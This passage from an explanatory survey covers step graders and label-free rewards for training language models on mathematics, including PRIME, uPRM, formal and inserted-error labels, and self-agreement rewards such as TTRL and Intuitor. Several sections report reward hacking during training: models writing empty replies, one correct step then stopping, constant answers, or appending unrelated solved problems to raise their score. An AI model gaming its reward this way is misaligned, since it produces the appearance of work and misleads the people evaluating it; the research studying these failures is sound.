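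But rewarding changes in the chance of success can also reward a mistake. Suppose a completer solves the equation 90 percent of the time from the start, 20 percent after the first sign error, and always after the second. The first error then earns −0.7, and the second earns +0.8 because it makes reaching the answer more likely, which is all this reward measures.

Cui and colleagues' PRIME method derives implicit rewards from outcome labels during reinforcement learning and combines them with the reward for the final answer, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It therefore needs no step labels, but it does need a way to mark each answer right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks with such binary outcomes.

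*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises the underlying approach for training on complete solutions and then scoring partial ones. A model could give a complete solution the right total reward but divide it badly among the steps. For instance, the flawed solution to the equation is labelled "correct", so training raises the combined reward of three steps, two of which are wrong.

### Which labels produce the best step graders?

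Yuan and colleagues found that their implicit PRM beat their version of Math-Shepherd using less than 1/38 of the training data, and that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. However, they tested each model by having it choose among complete solutions and checking the chosen solution's final answer. A grader can do well on this test without being good at finding wrong steps.

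Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, show how much the choice of test matters. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from continuations, a model judge and people (PRM800K). In one test, the PRMs picked the best of eight solutions, again judged by the final answer. The other was ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, and is low if either is low.

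| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best of eight (percent right) | ProcessBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. On best-of-eight, the differences were small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2 percent, higher than all three. On ProcessBench, human labels did clearly best with less than a third of the data. Human labels did especially well on hard problems, while continuation labels were best on GSM8K.

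The reversal probably happens because models often reach right answers through wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found that this happened more often on harder problems. A PRM that marks such solutions down is correct, but it can score lower when only the final answer counts. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the PRM trained on PRM800K found the error 38.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 3.8 percent for the same model trained on Math-Shepherd's data. Two PRMs that use implicit rewards found the error 23.5 and 27.4 percent of the time, and their overall F1 scores were only about 31.

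These results also help explain a disagreement with the Math-Shepherd paper, where continuation labels beat PRM800K on MATH. That comparison, too, counted only final answers. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large and that PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4, whose style differs from the models they were grading. The same mismatch complicates Zhang and colleagues' comparison with human labels. Their comparison of continuations with the model judge is fairer because both methods labelled the same solutions.

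Combining those two methods gave the best results. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge both pointed to the same step as the first error. This filter kept about 40 percent of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, built with this filter, scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels. Its training needed no human step labels, but it did need about 500,000 questions with reference answers and a judge that had itself been trained with human feedback.

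Human labels may not keep their lead over the judge's either. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 when it marked ProcessBench itself, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) updates Lightman and colleagues' selection idea by using a reasoning model to label only the examples about which the PRM is most uncertain. The resulting PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, at an estimated 6 percent of the labelling cost of earlier work.

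So grading steps in school and competition mathematics no longer requires people to mark each one. In other areas, it can be unclear what counts as a good step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before it answers. The researchers' own labels on 50 solutions matched the model's 84 percent of the time. They also compared the labels with those of a frontier model, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they provided "new useful information". A better labeller wouldn't necessarily help, because the criterion itself is vague, like the wording of the carriage problem.

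### Could outcome labels be enough?

Step labels would be unnecessary if outcome labels contained the same information. In their main theorem, Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, outcome labels contain nearly all of it.

Suppose that two first steps, A and A′, lead to the same position, from which the solver can take step B. Nobody grades the steps, but A followed by B earns a total of 0.9, and A′ followed by B earns 0.6. It follows that A is worth 0.3 more than A′. With enough recorded attempts, a learner can look for the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. If r̂ is the result, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every strategy π satisfies

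$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

J(π) is the true average total that the strategy π earns, and J with the subscript r̂ is the estimate of that total from the fitted rewards. H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C is the coverage coefficient, which is the largest factor by which π is more likely to take a particular step in a particular position than the recorded attempts are. The symbol ≲ means the bound leaves out a constant factor.

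Quadrupling the number of attempts therefore halves the bound on the error. Learning from outcomes may take more data than learning from step rewards, but the extra data needed grows only as a power of the number of steps, whereas earlier analyses suggested it could grow exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision does better in practice, the reason is probably the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

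The coverage condition is a problem for language models. If the "position" is all the text written so far, solutions that begin with A and A′ never reach the same position, and C can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for methods that treat each token as a step. The theorem still holds when C is that large, but its bound may be too loose to be useful.

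The theorem also assumes that the attempts already exist. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own attempts. They give an efficient method for a wide class of problems, but they also construct a two-step problem where outcome feedback does much worse than step rewards. If the reward depends on d unknown numbers, learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in d, while learning from step rewards takes roughly d².

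The theorem assumes that the recorded total equals the sum of the true step rewards, which can fail when the reasoning is faulty. Suppose each sound step in solving the equation earns 1/3 of a point. The flawed solution has one sound step, so it should earn 1/3, but the answer check records 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this case, and no number of such records would reveal the mistake.

The condition does hold if the reward is defined as 1 for a right final answer and 0 for everything before it. But then the sign errors don't lower the reward, so a learner that maximises it perfectly need not avoid them. Jia and colleagues' result therefore supports using outcome labels for learning to get right answers, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning behind those answers is sound. To find that out, the steps must be judged separately, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026)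 tries to do without step labels or reference answers.

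## Can a step grader be trained with no correctness labels?

The step graders described so far mostly learned from people's marks or from an answer key. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues use neither in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. Their grader, uPRM, learns to find a solution's first wrong step from the probabilities that a general-purpose language model gives to the symbols "+" and "−". It finds errors better than the same model used as a plain judge, but it still misses more than half of them.

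### Scoring a guess about the first error

The scoring model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a solution one step at a time. Its prompt asks for "+" after a correct step, "−" after a wrong one, and no other comment. To test a guess about the first error, the software fills in the replies itself, with "+" after every earlier step and "−" after the suspected one. It then looks up how probable the model found each reply. The score for a first error at step j is

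$$S(j)=\log p_j^{-}+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

where the two p terms are the model's probabilities for "−" and "+" after a step, rescaled to add up to 1. For the guess that there is no error, every step gets a "+" and the first term drops out.

Take the three-step solution to 10 − (x − 3) = 8, which goes wrong at step 1 and again at step 2 but ends at the right answer. Suppose the model's probabilities for "+" after the three steps are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

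| Guess | Replies filled in | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | − | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| First error at step 2 | + − | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | −1.97 |
| First error at step 3 | + + − | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056 | −2.88 |
| No error | + + + | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 | −0.69 |

"No error" scores highest, so a judge that relied on these scores would miss the mistake.

Gadetsky and colleagues try to improve on this by scoring about 13 solutions together. They join the solutions, each with its guessed marks, into one long text and average the scores. The marks on earlier solutions then act as worked examples for later ones. If sign errors are marked as mistakes in those examples, the model might raise its probability for "−" after step 1 of our solution from 0.3 to 0.6 (also invented). "First error at step 1" would then score −0.51 and "no error" −1.24, which reverses the ranking.

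Joint scoring can reward marks that are easy to predict but wrong. If every solution in the batch has the verdict "no error", the model predicts the same verdict for the next one, and the score is high. The same happens if every solution is marked wrong at step 1. After seeing both patterns, the researchers added a penalty that applies when these two verdicts together make up more than roughly three quarters of a batch. The penalty wouldn't catch subtler patterns, such as one kind of mistake consistently going unmarked. Internal coherence maximization, a method covered later, also searches for labels that can be predicted from one another and needs a similar safeguard.

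The grader itself is a copy of the scoring model with a small number of trainable parameters added. It proposes a first-error position for each solution in a batch, the original model scores the proposals, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[S(j_n\mid j_1,\dots,j_{n-1})+\gamma\,H(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_n))\Big]$$

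where j_n is the proposed position for solution τ_n, and the score depends on the earlier solutions and their marks. H is the entropy of the grader's guesses, which is high when it spreads its probability over many positions, and γ sets how much that counts. After training, uPRM reads one solution at a time, like any other process reward model.

### How well it finds errors and chooses answers

On ProcessBench, the benchmark from the previous section, a grader must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The plain judge in this comparison is the same Qwen model scoring each solution separately.

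| Source of problems | Judge (F1) | uPRM (F1) | First errors found by judge (percent) | First errors found by uPRM (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 37 | 44 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 33 | 41 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 22 | 35 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 19 | 34 |

The gains are consistent and largest on the hardest problems. They probably don't come from familiarity with the test questions, because uPRM improved more on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH than on MATH, where its training solutions cover most of the test problems.

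The judge is a weak baseline, however, because it must answer with one symbol and can't reason first. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that general models asked to write a critique did better than the process reward models available at the time. Comparing uPRM with the judge also doesn't separate the effects of joint scoring and extra training, since uPRM had both. uPRM's average F1 of 48.4 is well below the 56.5 that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached after training on human step labels.

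The results look better when the task is to choose among finished answers. Gadetsky and colleagues trained another grader, sPRM, using the same model and solutions but with the human labels included. Given eight answers to each question, uPRM chose a correct one 60.1 percent of the time on average, and sPRM did so 60.0 percent of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1 percent.

That near-tie is weak evidence that labels add nothing, because this test hardly separates any of the graders. The other eight, trained in very different ways, all scored between 60.0 and 60.8. The comparison also leaves out majority voting, so it's hard to tell how much any grader contributed.

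uPRM made a clearer difference to small models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 14.6 percent with one attempt and 31.7 percent when uPRM guided a search with a budget of 256 attempts, which was 6.9 points better than a majority vote. But uPRM has about fourteen times as many parameters as that model, so some of the gain probably comes from the larger model's knowledge of mathematics. With larger models writing the answers, the majority vote was much harder to beat.

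### What happens when a model trains against it

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on competition problems, using a method that values a solution at close to the grade of its worst step. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model in training | Answer check | uPRM | sPRM |
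|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6* | Hacked too early to evaluate |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 | Hacked too early to evaluate |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 | 45.8* |

*At least one run ended in reward hacking, so the figure uses the last saved versions from before it.

With sPRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations and the 1.5-billion-parameter model after several hundred. The models eventually wrote empty or nearly empty replies, which received a reward of about 0.65 out of 1 from sPRM. With uPRM, both mathematics models completed all 532 iterations with no sign of hacking.

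Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack uPRM after about 100 iterations, compared with about 30 for sPRM. It wrote one correct step and stopped. When asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote down the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, solved neither, and received a score of 0.99. The score was high because uPRM had learned only to detect wrong steps, and nothing the model wrote was wrong. Adding an answer check on 10 percent of the data didn't prevent the hacking.

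To learn why uPRM held up better, the researchers trained another grader on uPRM's marks by ordinary supervised learning. Qwen2.5-7B no longer produced empty replies when it trained against this grader, but it learned to put the whole solution into a single long step. The researchers conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels and less on how the grader learned from them. This is reasonable, but they trained only one model against the grader, and the experiment doesn't show which feature of the human labels made empty replies score well.

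### What people still supply

The abstract describes a method that "requires no human supervision", neither step annotations nor checks on final answers. Later in the paper, the claim is only that the setup is "fully unsupervised with respect to these labels", meaning labels for whether steps are correct, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's post-training had not used any.

The narrower claim is the accurate one. Nobody marks a step or supplies a reference answer during uPRM's training, which removes the first two of the six places where human judgement enters. (By contrast, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes only the step labels. It rewards a grader for predicting whether the final answer is right, and uses the step marks that the grader writes along the way.)

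The scoring model is the largest remaining source of human judgement. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), its post-training began with millions of examples, including mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, and continued with two stages of reinforcement learning. uPRM mostly makes better use of what this model already learned. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that self-generated rewards "remain bounded by the model's prior" without external verification.

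People also wrote the specification, in this case a prompt instructing the model to be strict and to count every step after the first error as wrong.

uPRM's training solutions come from PRM800K, with the human labels removed. Those labels still affect which solutions are in the dataset, because Lightman and colleagues used a grader trained on them to pick out convincing wrong answers. Only 14.2 percent of the solutions reach the correct final answer. It's unclear how well uPRM would learn from solutions that weren't selected this way.

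Gadetsky and colleagues also had to choose γ, so they tried three values and watched the training curves. At 1, the grader's guesses became almost certain by step 400, and at 9 they stayed close to uniform, so the researchers chose 3. The joint score was highest at 1, so using that score alone would have selected the value they considered prone to overfitting. They also report that in early experiments the score was usually higher for marks close to the truth, which they could only have known from labels.

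Human judgement is most visible in the final evaluation. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and gave each solution to three of them. If the three disagreed, more annotators joined, up to five in total, until three gave the same verdict. The researchers dropped the solutions that never got three matching verdicts, about 30 percent of the total. Annotators were often unsure about the harder problems, so the researchers also gave them reference solutions.

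An answer key couldn't have replaced these annotators, who found a wrong step in 51.8 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions with the right final answer. The benchmark leaves out solutions that experts couldn't agree on, so it doesn't show how uPRM handles the most debatable steps.

### Step labels from formal tools

Another way to avoid human step labels is to have models reason in a formal language, where software can check each step. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

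Suppose that A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The question is whether C follows, and a model answers yes in two steps:

1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

The answer is right, but the second step cites the wrong rule. For each step, Z3 searches for a case in which everything the step cites is true and its conclusion is false. No such case exists for step 1, but one exists for step 2, with B true and C false, so Z3 labels step 2 incorrect. Math-Shepherd could easily have passed step 2, because it grades a step by whether continuations reach the right answer.

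Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. Half the steps came from logic problems, and the rest came from attempts to prove answers to school word problems in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. They trained graders on these labels and tested them on ordinary prose. On ProcessBench, the share of comparisons in which a grader scored a sound step above a faulty one rose from 67.4 to 77.3 percent for a Llama model and from 75.9 to 85.8 percent for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the graders chose among seven answers to each mathematics problem, the gains were only 1.7 and 1.4 points.

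So formal labels help with informal reasoning, although they can make a grader too strict. In one solution, a model rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, which didn't affect the answer. The Llama grader gave that step 1.00 before training and 0.68 afterwards.

A formal label also shows only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. As with Lean, it can't show whether the formal version of a problem matches what the problem's writer meant.

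### Step labels from inserted errors

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, deliberately introduce errors into correct reasoning. Their software builds a chain of logical steps and verifies each one. It then replaces one step with an error and recalculates every later step to be consistent with it. For most kinds of error, it also checks that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A language model then turns both the correct and the altered chain into prose.

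For example, suppose that exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false. The second must then be true, but the software writes a broken chain in which the second is false too. Because the software put the error there, nobody has to look for it.

Chi and Wang generated 20,000 examples with eleven kinds of error. Training on them raised a Llama model's F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still a poor score. They also had their graders choose among eight answers to logic and language problems. The Qwen grader's choices averaged 61.5 percent accuracy, compared with 54.0 percent for a majority vote.

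For Llama, it's less clear whether the grader beat the vote. The paper reports 59.1 percent for the grader and 57.4 for the vote, but the vote's seven listed scores average 60.9. One of them, 72.0 percent on a test of reasoning about time, is higher than the 60.4 listed for a perfect selector, which is impossible. The entries for that test are probably wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues object that inserted errors are artificial. That seems fair here, since 54 percent of the errors Chi and Wang inserted confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one of". Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss many mistakes that language models make. Even realistic errors may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that inserted errors in multiplication covered nearly all of a model's own errors, yet training on them didn't teach the model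 to correct itself. Grading might be easier to learn from inserted errors than self-correction, though.

The two methods also disagree about what an error is.

| Case | Formal checking | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion doesn't follow from what the step cites | Labelled wrong, whatever the mistake | Included only if it fits one of the eleven types |
| A step repeats something already established | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong |
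| A sound step builds on an earlier false result | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong |
| The formal version misreads the question | Not detected | Not represented |

Formal checking would mark the first two steps of the flawed equation wrong and the third correct, because x = 5 follows from 10 − x = 5. Chi and Wang's rule would mark all three wrong.

### Mistakes that later steps repair

Marking everything after the first error as wrong is a problem when a model notices its mistake and fixes it, as reasoning models often do. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for this by estimating two probabilities at each step. One, α, is the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning, and the other, β, is the chance that it repairs broken reasoning. If g is the probability that the reasoning is sound, then

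$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If g has fallen to 0.2 after a likely mistake, and the next step has an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.7, g rises to 0.74. When the researchers set β to zero, which ruled out repair, accuracy in a search guided by the grader fell from 72.2 to 68.9 percent.

One grader learned from a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and from right-or-wrong labels on whole solutions. A second version of it used its own confident predictions as pseudo-labels. That version averaged 66.1 percent when choosing among finished answers, compared with 69.1 percent for a grader trained only on the human step labels, but it did better as a reward for reinforcement learning.

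Removing the human step labels from Gan and colleagues' full method barely changed its accuracy at choosing answers, which fell from 74.4 to 74.2 percent, but lowered its ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 56.2.

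## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

uPRM and the other step graders are separate from the models they train. A simpler approach drops the grader and computes the reward from the model's own answers or probabilities. Models trained this way often improve at first, sometimes as much as models trained with an answer key. If training continues on enough problems, accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

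### Rewards for agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without using the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions and a program finds the most common final answer. If the solutions end in answers a₁ to a_N, solution i earns

$$r_i=\mathbf{1}\big[a_i=\mathrm{mode}(a_1,\dots,a_N)\big]$$

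which is 1 for a match with the most common answer and 0 otherwise. That answer is a pseudo-label and does the job of the reference answer in RLVR. Researchers call this a majority vote, although the winner may have far fewer than half the votes. SRT (self-rewarded training), the method from Shafayat and colleagues, uses the same reward.

EMPO, from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), groups answers by meaning and sets each answer's reward to the fraction of all answers that are in its group. On the carriage problem, where six answers were $105 and two were $75, TTRL would give each $105 answer a reward of 1 and each $75 answer a reward of 0. EMPO would give them 0.75 and 0.25, respectively.

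TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. The votes probably don't account for all of the improvement, because random rewards also raise this model's MATH-500 score a lot. But Llama models gain little from random rewards, and TTRL still raised a Llama 3.1 model's MATH-500 score from 48.6 to 63.7 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model's score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

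The gain on AIME is surprising because, at the start of training, the answer with the most votes was correct on only 37 percent of problems. Yet 92 percent of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". For example, if ten attempts are all wrong and only two of them agree, those two earn an undeserved reward of 1, but the other eight correctly earn 0.

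However, the 92 percent figure overstates how good the signal is. In this example, GRPO would give each of the two popular answers an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5. The two mistaken rewards therefore count as much as the eight correct ones combined.

### Rewards for confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, don't compare answers at all. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a solution y to question x for the model's "self-certainty" while writing it:

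$$r(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the solution and U is the uniform distribution, which makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction for the next token is from U. RENT, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), instead uses entropy to measure how concentrated the prediction is, and rewards low entropy.

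If a model with a four-token vocabulary gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the self-certainty is 0.43 and RENT's reward is −0.94. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the rewards rise to 2.08 and −0.17, whether or not the favoured token is correct.

These rewards can still help if a model tends to be more confident when it is right. Training with Intuitor on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, slightly below the 63.6 percent from training with the answer key. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model trained with Intuitor scored 15.3 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the one trained with the answer key.

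Some of the largest gains probably came largely from learning to write coherent replies rather than from better mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K, but before training it had mostly answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

### How the leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what these rewards do to a model's probabilities. Suppose a model is solving 10 − (x − 3) = 8. It gives the correct answer, 5, with probability 0.30. It answers −1, the result of a sign error, with probability 0.45, and 1 with probability 0.25. With enough samples, −1 wins the vote and earns a reward of 1. If each update goes as far as the reward favours, the new probabilities are

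$$\pi'(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\,r(y)}}{Z}$$

where Z makes them add up to 1. (The paper's version divides r by a number β that controls the size of the update. Here β is 1.)

| | 5 (correct) | −1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After one update | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| After two updates | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

If the model had started with a probability of 0.60 on the correct answer, the same two updates would have raised it to 0.80 and then 0.92. The reward rule is the same in both cases and includes no information that distinguishes them.

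Each update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e, or about 2.7. He et al. prove that if the same answer stays in the lead, and each update moves at least a fixed fraction of the way to its optimum, that answer's probability converges to 1. They use the term "sharpening" for this process, in which the model becomes certain of the answer it was already most likely to give.

In four tests on single MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per vote, the leading answer started with between 7 and 15 percent of the votes and had at least 98.5 percent after 50 training steps. The researchers also used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 the model just became more certain.

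The full proof covers only majority voting. For most other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch the proof. They say self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because a solution can have high self-certainty even if the model isn't likely to write it.

The theorem also describes one problem at a time, and training on several problems can do better than it suggests. If training only moved the model to its initial majority answer on each problem, the trained model could never beat the untrained model's majority vote. Yet after TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 68.1 percent of the time with a single attempt, while a vote over 1,024 attempts by the untrained model scored 50.8 percent. (He and colleagues say these results are for AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.) Learning from some problems must have changed which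 answer won on others. So sharpening explains the direction of training on each problem, but it doesn't limit accuracy to that of the initial majority vote.

### The rise and the fall

To see how long the gains last, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems, and rewarded answers that matched the model's most common answer to each problem. Early in training, the model matched or beat a copy trained with the answer key on three benchmarks. Its accuracy then fell while its reward continued to rise.

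Across five different rewards, the model eventually got worse with nearly every setting tried for the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per problem and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With majority voting as the reward, the drift penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

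Shafayat and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier. On the DAPO problems, their model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final performance reached by training with labels. Its performance then collapsed, and it answered every question with a string of essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer. A model that always answers "1" gets the full reward because it always agrees with itself, and learning to do that may be easier than learning mathematics.

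How a model fails depends on how the reward measures agreement or confidence.

| Reward | What happened to the model | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly | Only the final answer counts, so there is little to gain from odd wording |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Accuracy declined slowly | The reward pushes less hard towards the single likeliest text |
| Probability of the whole solution | Answers became too short | Every extra token lowers the product of the probabilities |
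| Average entropy (RENT) or average log-probability | Text became repetitive | Repeated words are easy to predict and improve the average |

The third failure arises because a solution's probability falls as it gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.00003.

Self-certainty is a partial exception to the paper's conclusion that collapse is inevitable. A model trained on it hadn't collapsed after one pass through the data, and when the researchers varied the number of solutions per problem, accuracy stayed stable but hardly improved. The developers of self-certainty had found that when a frozen copy of the original model measured certainty, the model in training learned by about step 100 to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward and ruined its accuracy.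 They report that letting the scorer change along with the model prevents this. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether optimising average self-certainty produces lasting gains, and proposes comparing certainty across solutions and using the feedback selectively.

### Why collapse needs many problems

Whether training stays stable depends heavily on the number of training problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Across three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. Test-time training, in which a model trains on the test problems themselves, is therefore one of the safer uses of these rewards, since many tests are small. When a model trained on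 the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy on them rose and then levelled off.

Sharpening alone can't explain this, because it would happen to each problem regardless of how many others there were. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes it to parameters that all problems share. Suppose that every question has a yes/no answer, and that the model leans towards yes on half of them and no on the rest. Problem i has the score

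$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where a positive score means the model leans towards yes. The parameter u_i affects only this problem, v affects all of them, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

If chance makes v slightly positive, every problem moves a little towards yes. The votes become more lopsided on problems that already lean towards yes, which strengthens their push towards yes, and more even on problems that lean towards no, which weakens their push towards no. The total push on v is now towards yes, so v grows further. With three votes per problem, this feedback works only while the probability of yes is between about 21 and 79 percent. Outside that range, a problem counteracts the shared push.

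Training is therefore a race. If there are N problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the signal, while v receives signal from all of them. With more problems, the individual answers take longer to settle, and the shared bias has longer to grow. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}$$

where δ is the size of the initial chance bias, a is the model's initial confidence, F(a) is how fast a problem with that confidence sharpens, and F* is the fastest it can sharpen. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In one set of simulations the threshold was about 536 problems. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting value of 80 percent. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50 percent.

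Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide which half of a six-digit input has the larger digit sum. One version had no parameter that could shift all answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added such a parameter back, the collapse returned. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks, but Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, and the theory was a poor guide to which networks would fail. One network that should have been safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

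Adding a reward for balancing yes and no answers across problems stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It learned another rule, which split its answers evenly but was unrelated to the sums.

### Improvement from wrong votes

When a model trains on only a few problems, rewarding it for matching a wrong majority answer may do no harm. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was wrong and usually had more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 training steps, the most common answer to every problem was still wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

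He and colleagues suggest that the model memorised these few wrong answers without changing its general approach, and that being more decisive helped on problems where its leading answer was right. This is plausible, but the experiment used a Qwen model and had no random-reward control on the same 32 problems, so it's hard to tell whether the votes contributed anything.

A model's earlier training seems to matter more than the choice of reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards had become almost entirely wrong by step 200. Another model of the same size had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and its rewards stayed more than 80 percent correct throughout. DeepSeek-R1 had trained on problems with stored answers, so the second model's stability came partly from an answer key.

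### Who decides when to stop?

If accuracy rises and then falls, someone has to stop training near the peak. Shafayat and colleagues would use their small labelled set to decide when to stop. Zuo and colleagues instead fixed the number of passes for each test, using more for smaller and harder tests: 10 for MATH-500, 30 for AMC and 80 for AIME.

A warning sign of collapse that doesn't require labels would be better. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point just as accuracy fell, and both changes can be seen without labels. But the reward also rose quickly to its maximum in the stable 32-problem runs, so we can't tell harmless agreement from collapse by a high reward alone.

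He and colleagues measure how soon the collapse happens by training a model by majority vote and recording the step at which fewer than 1 percent of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. The test could therefore help developers choose a base model, and it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with the key.

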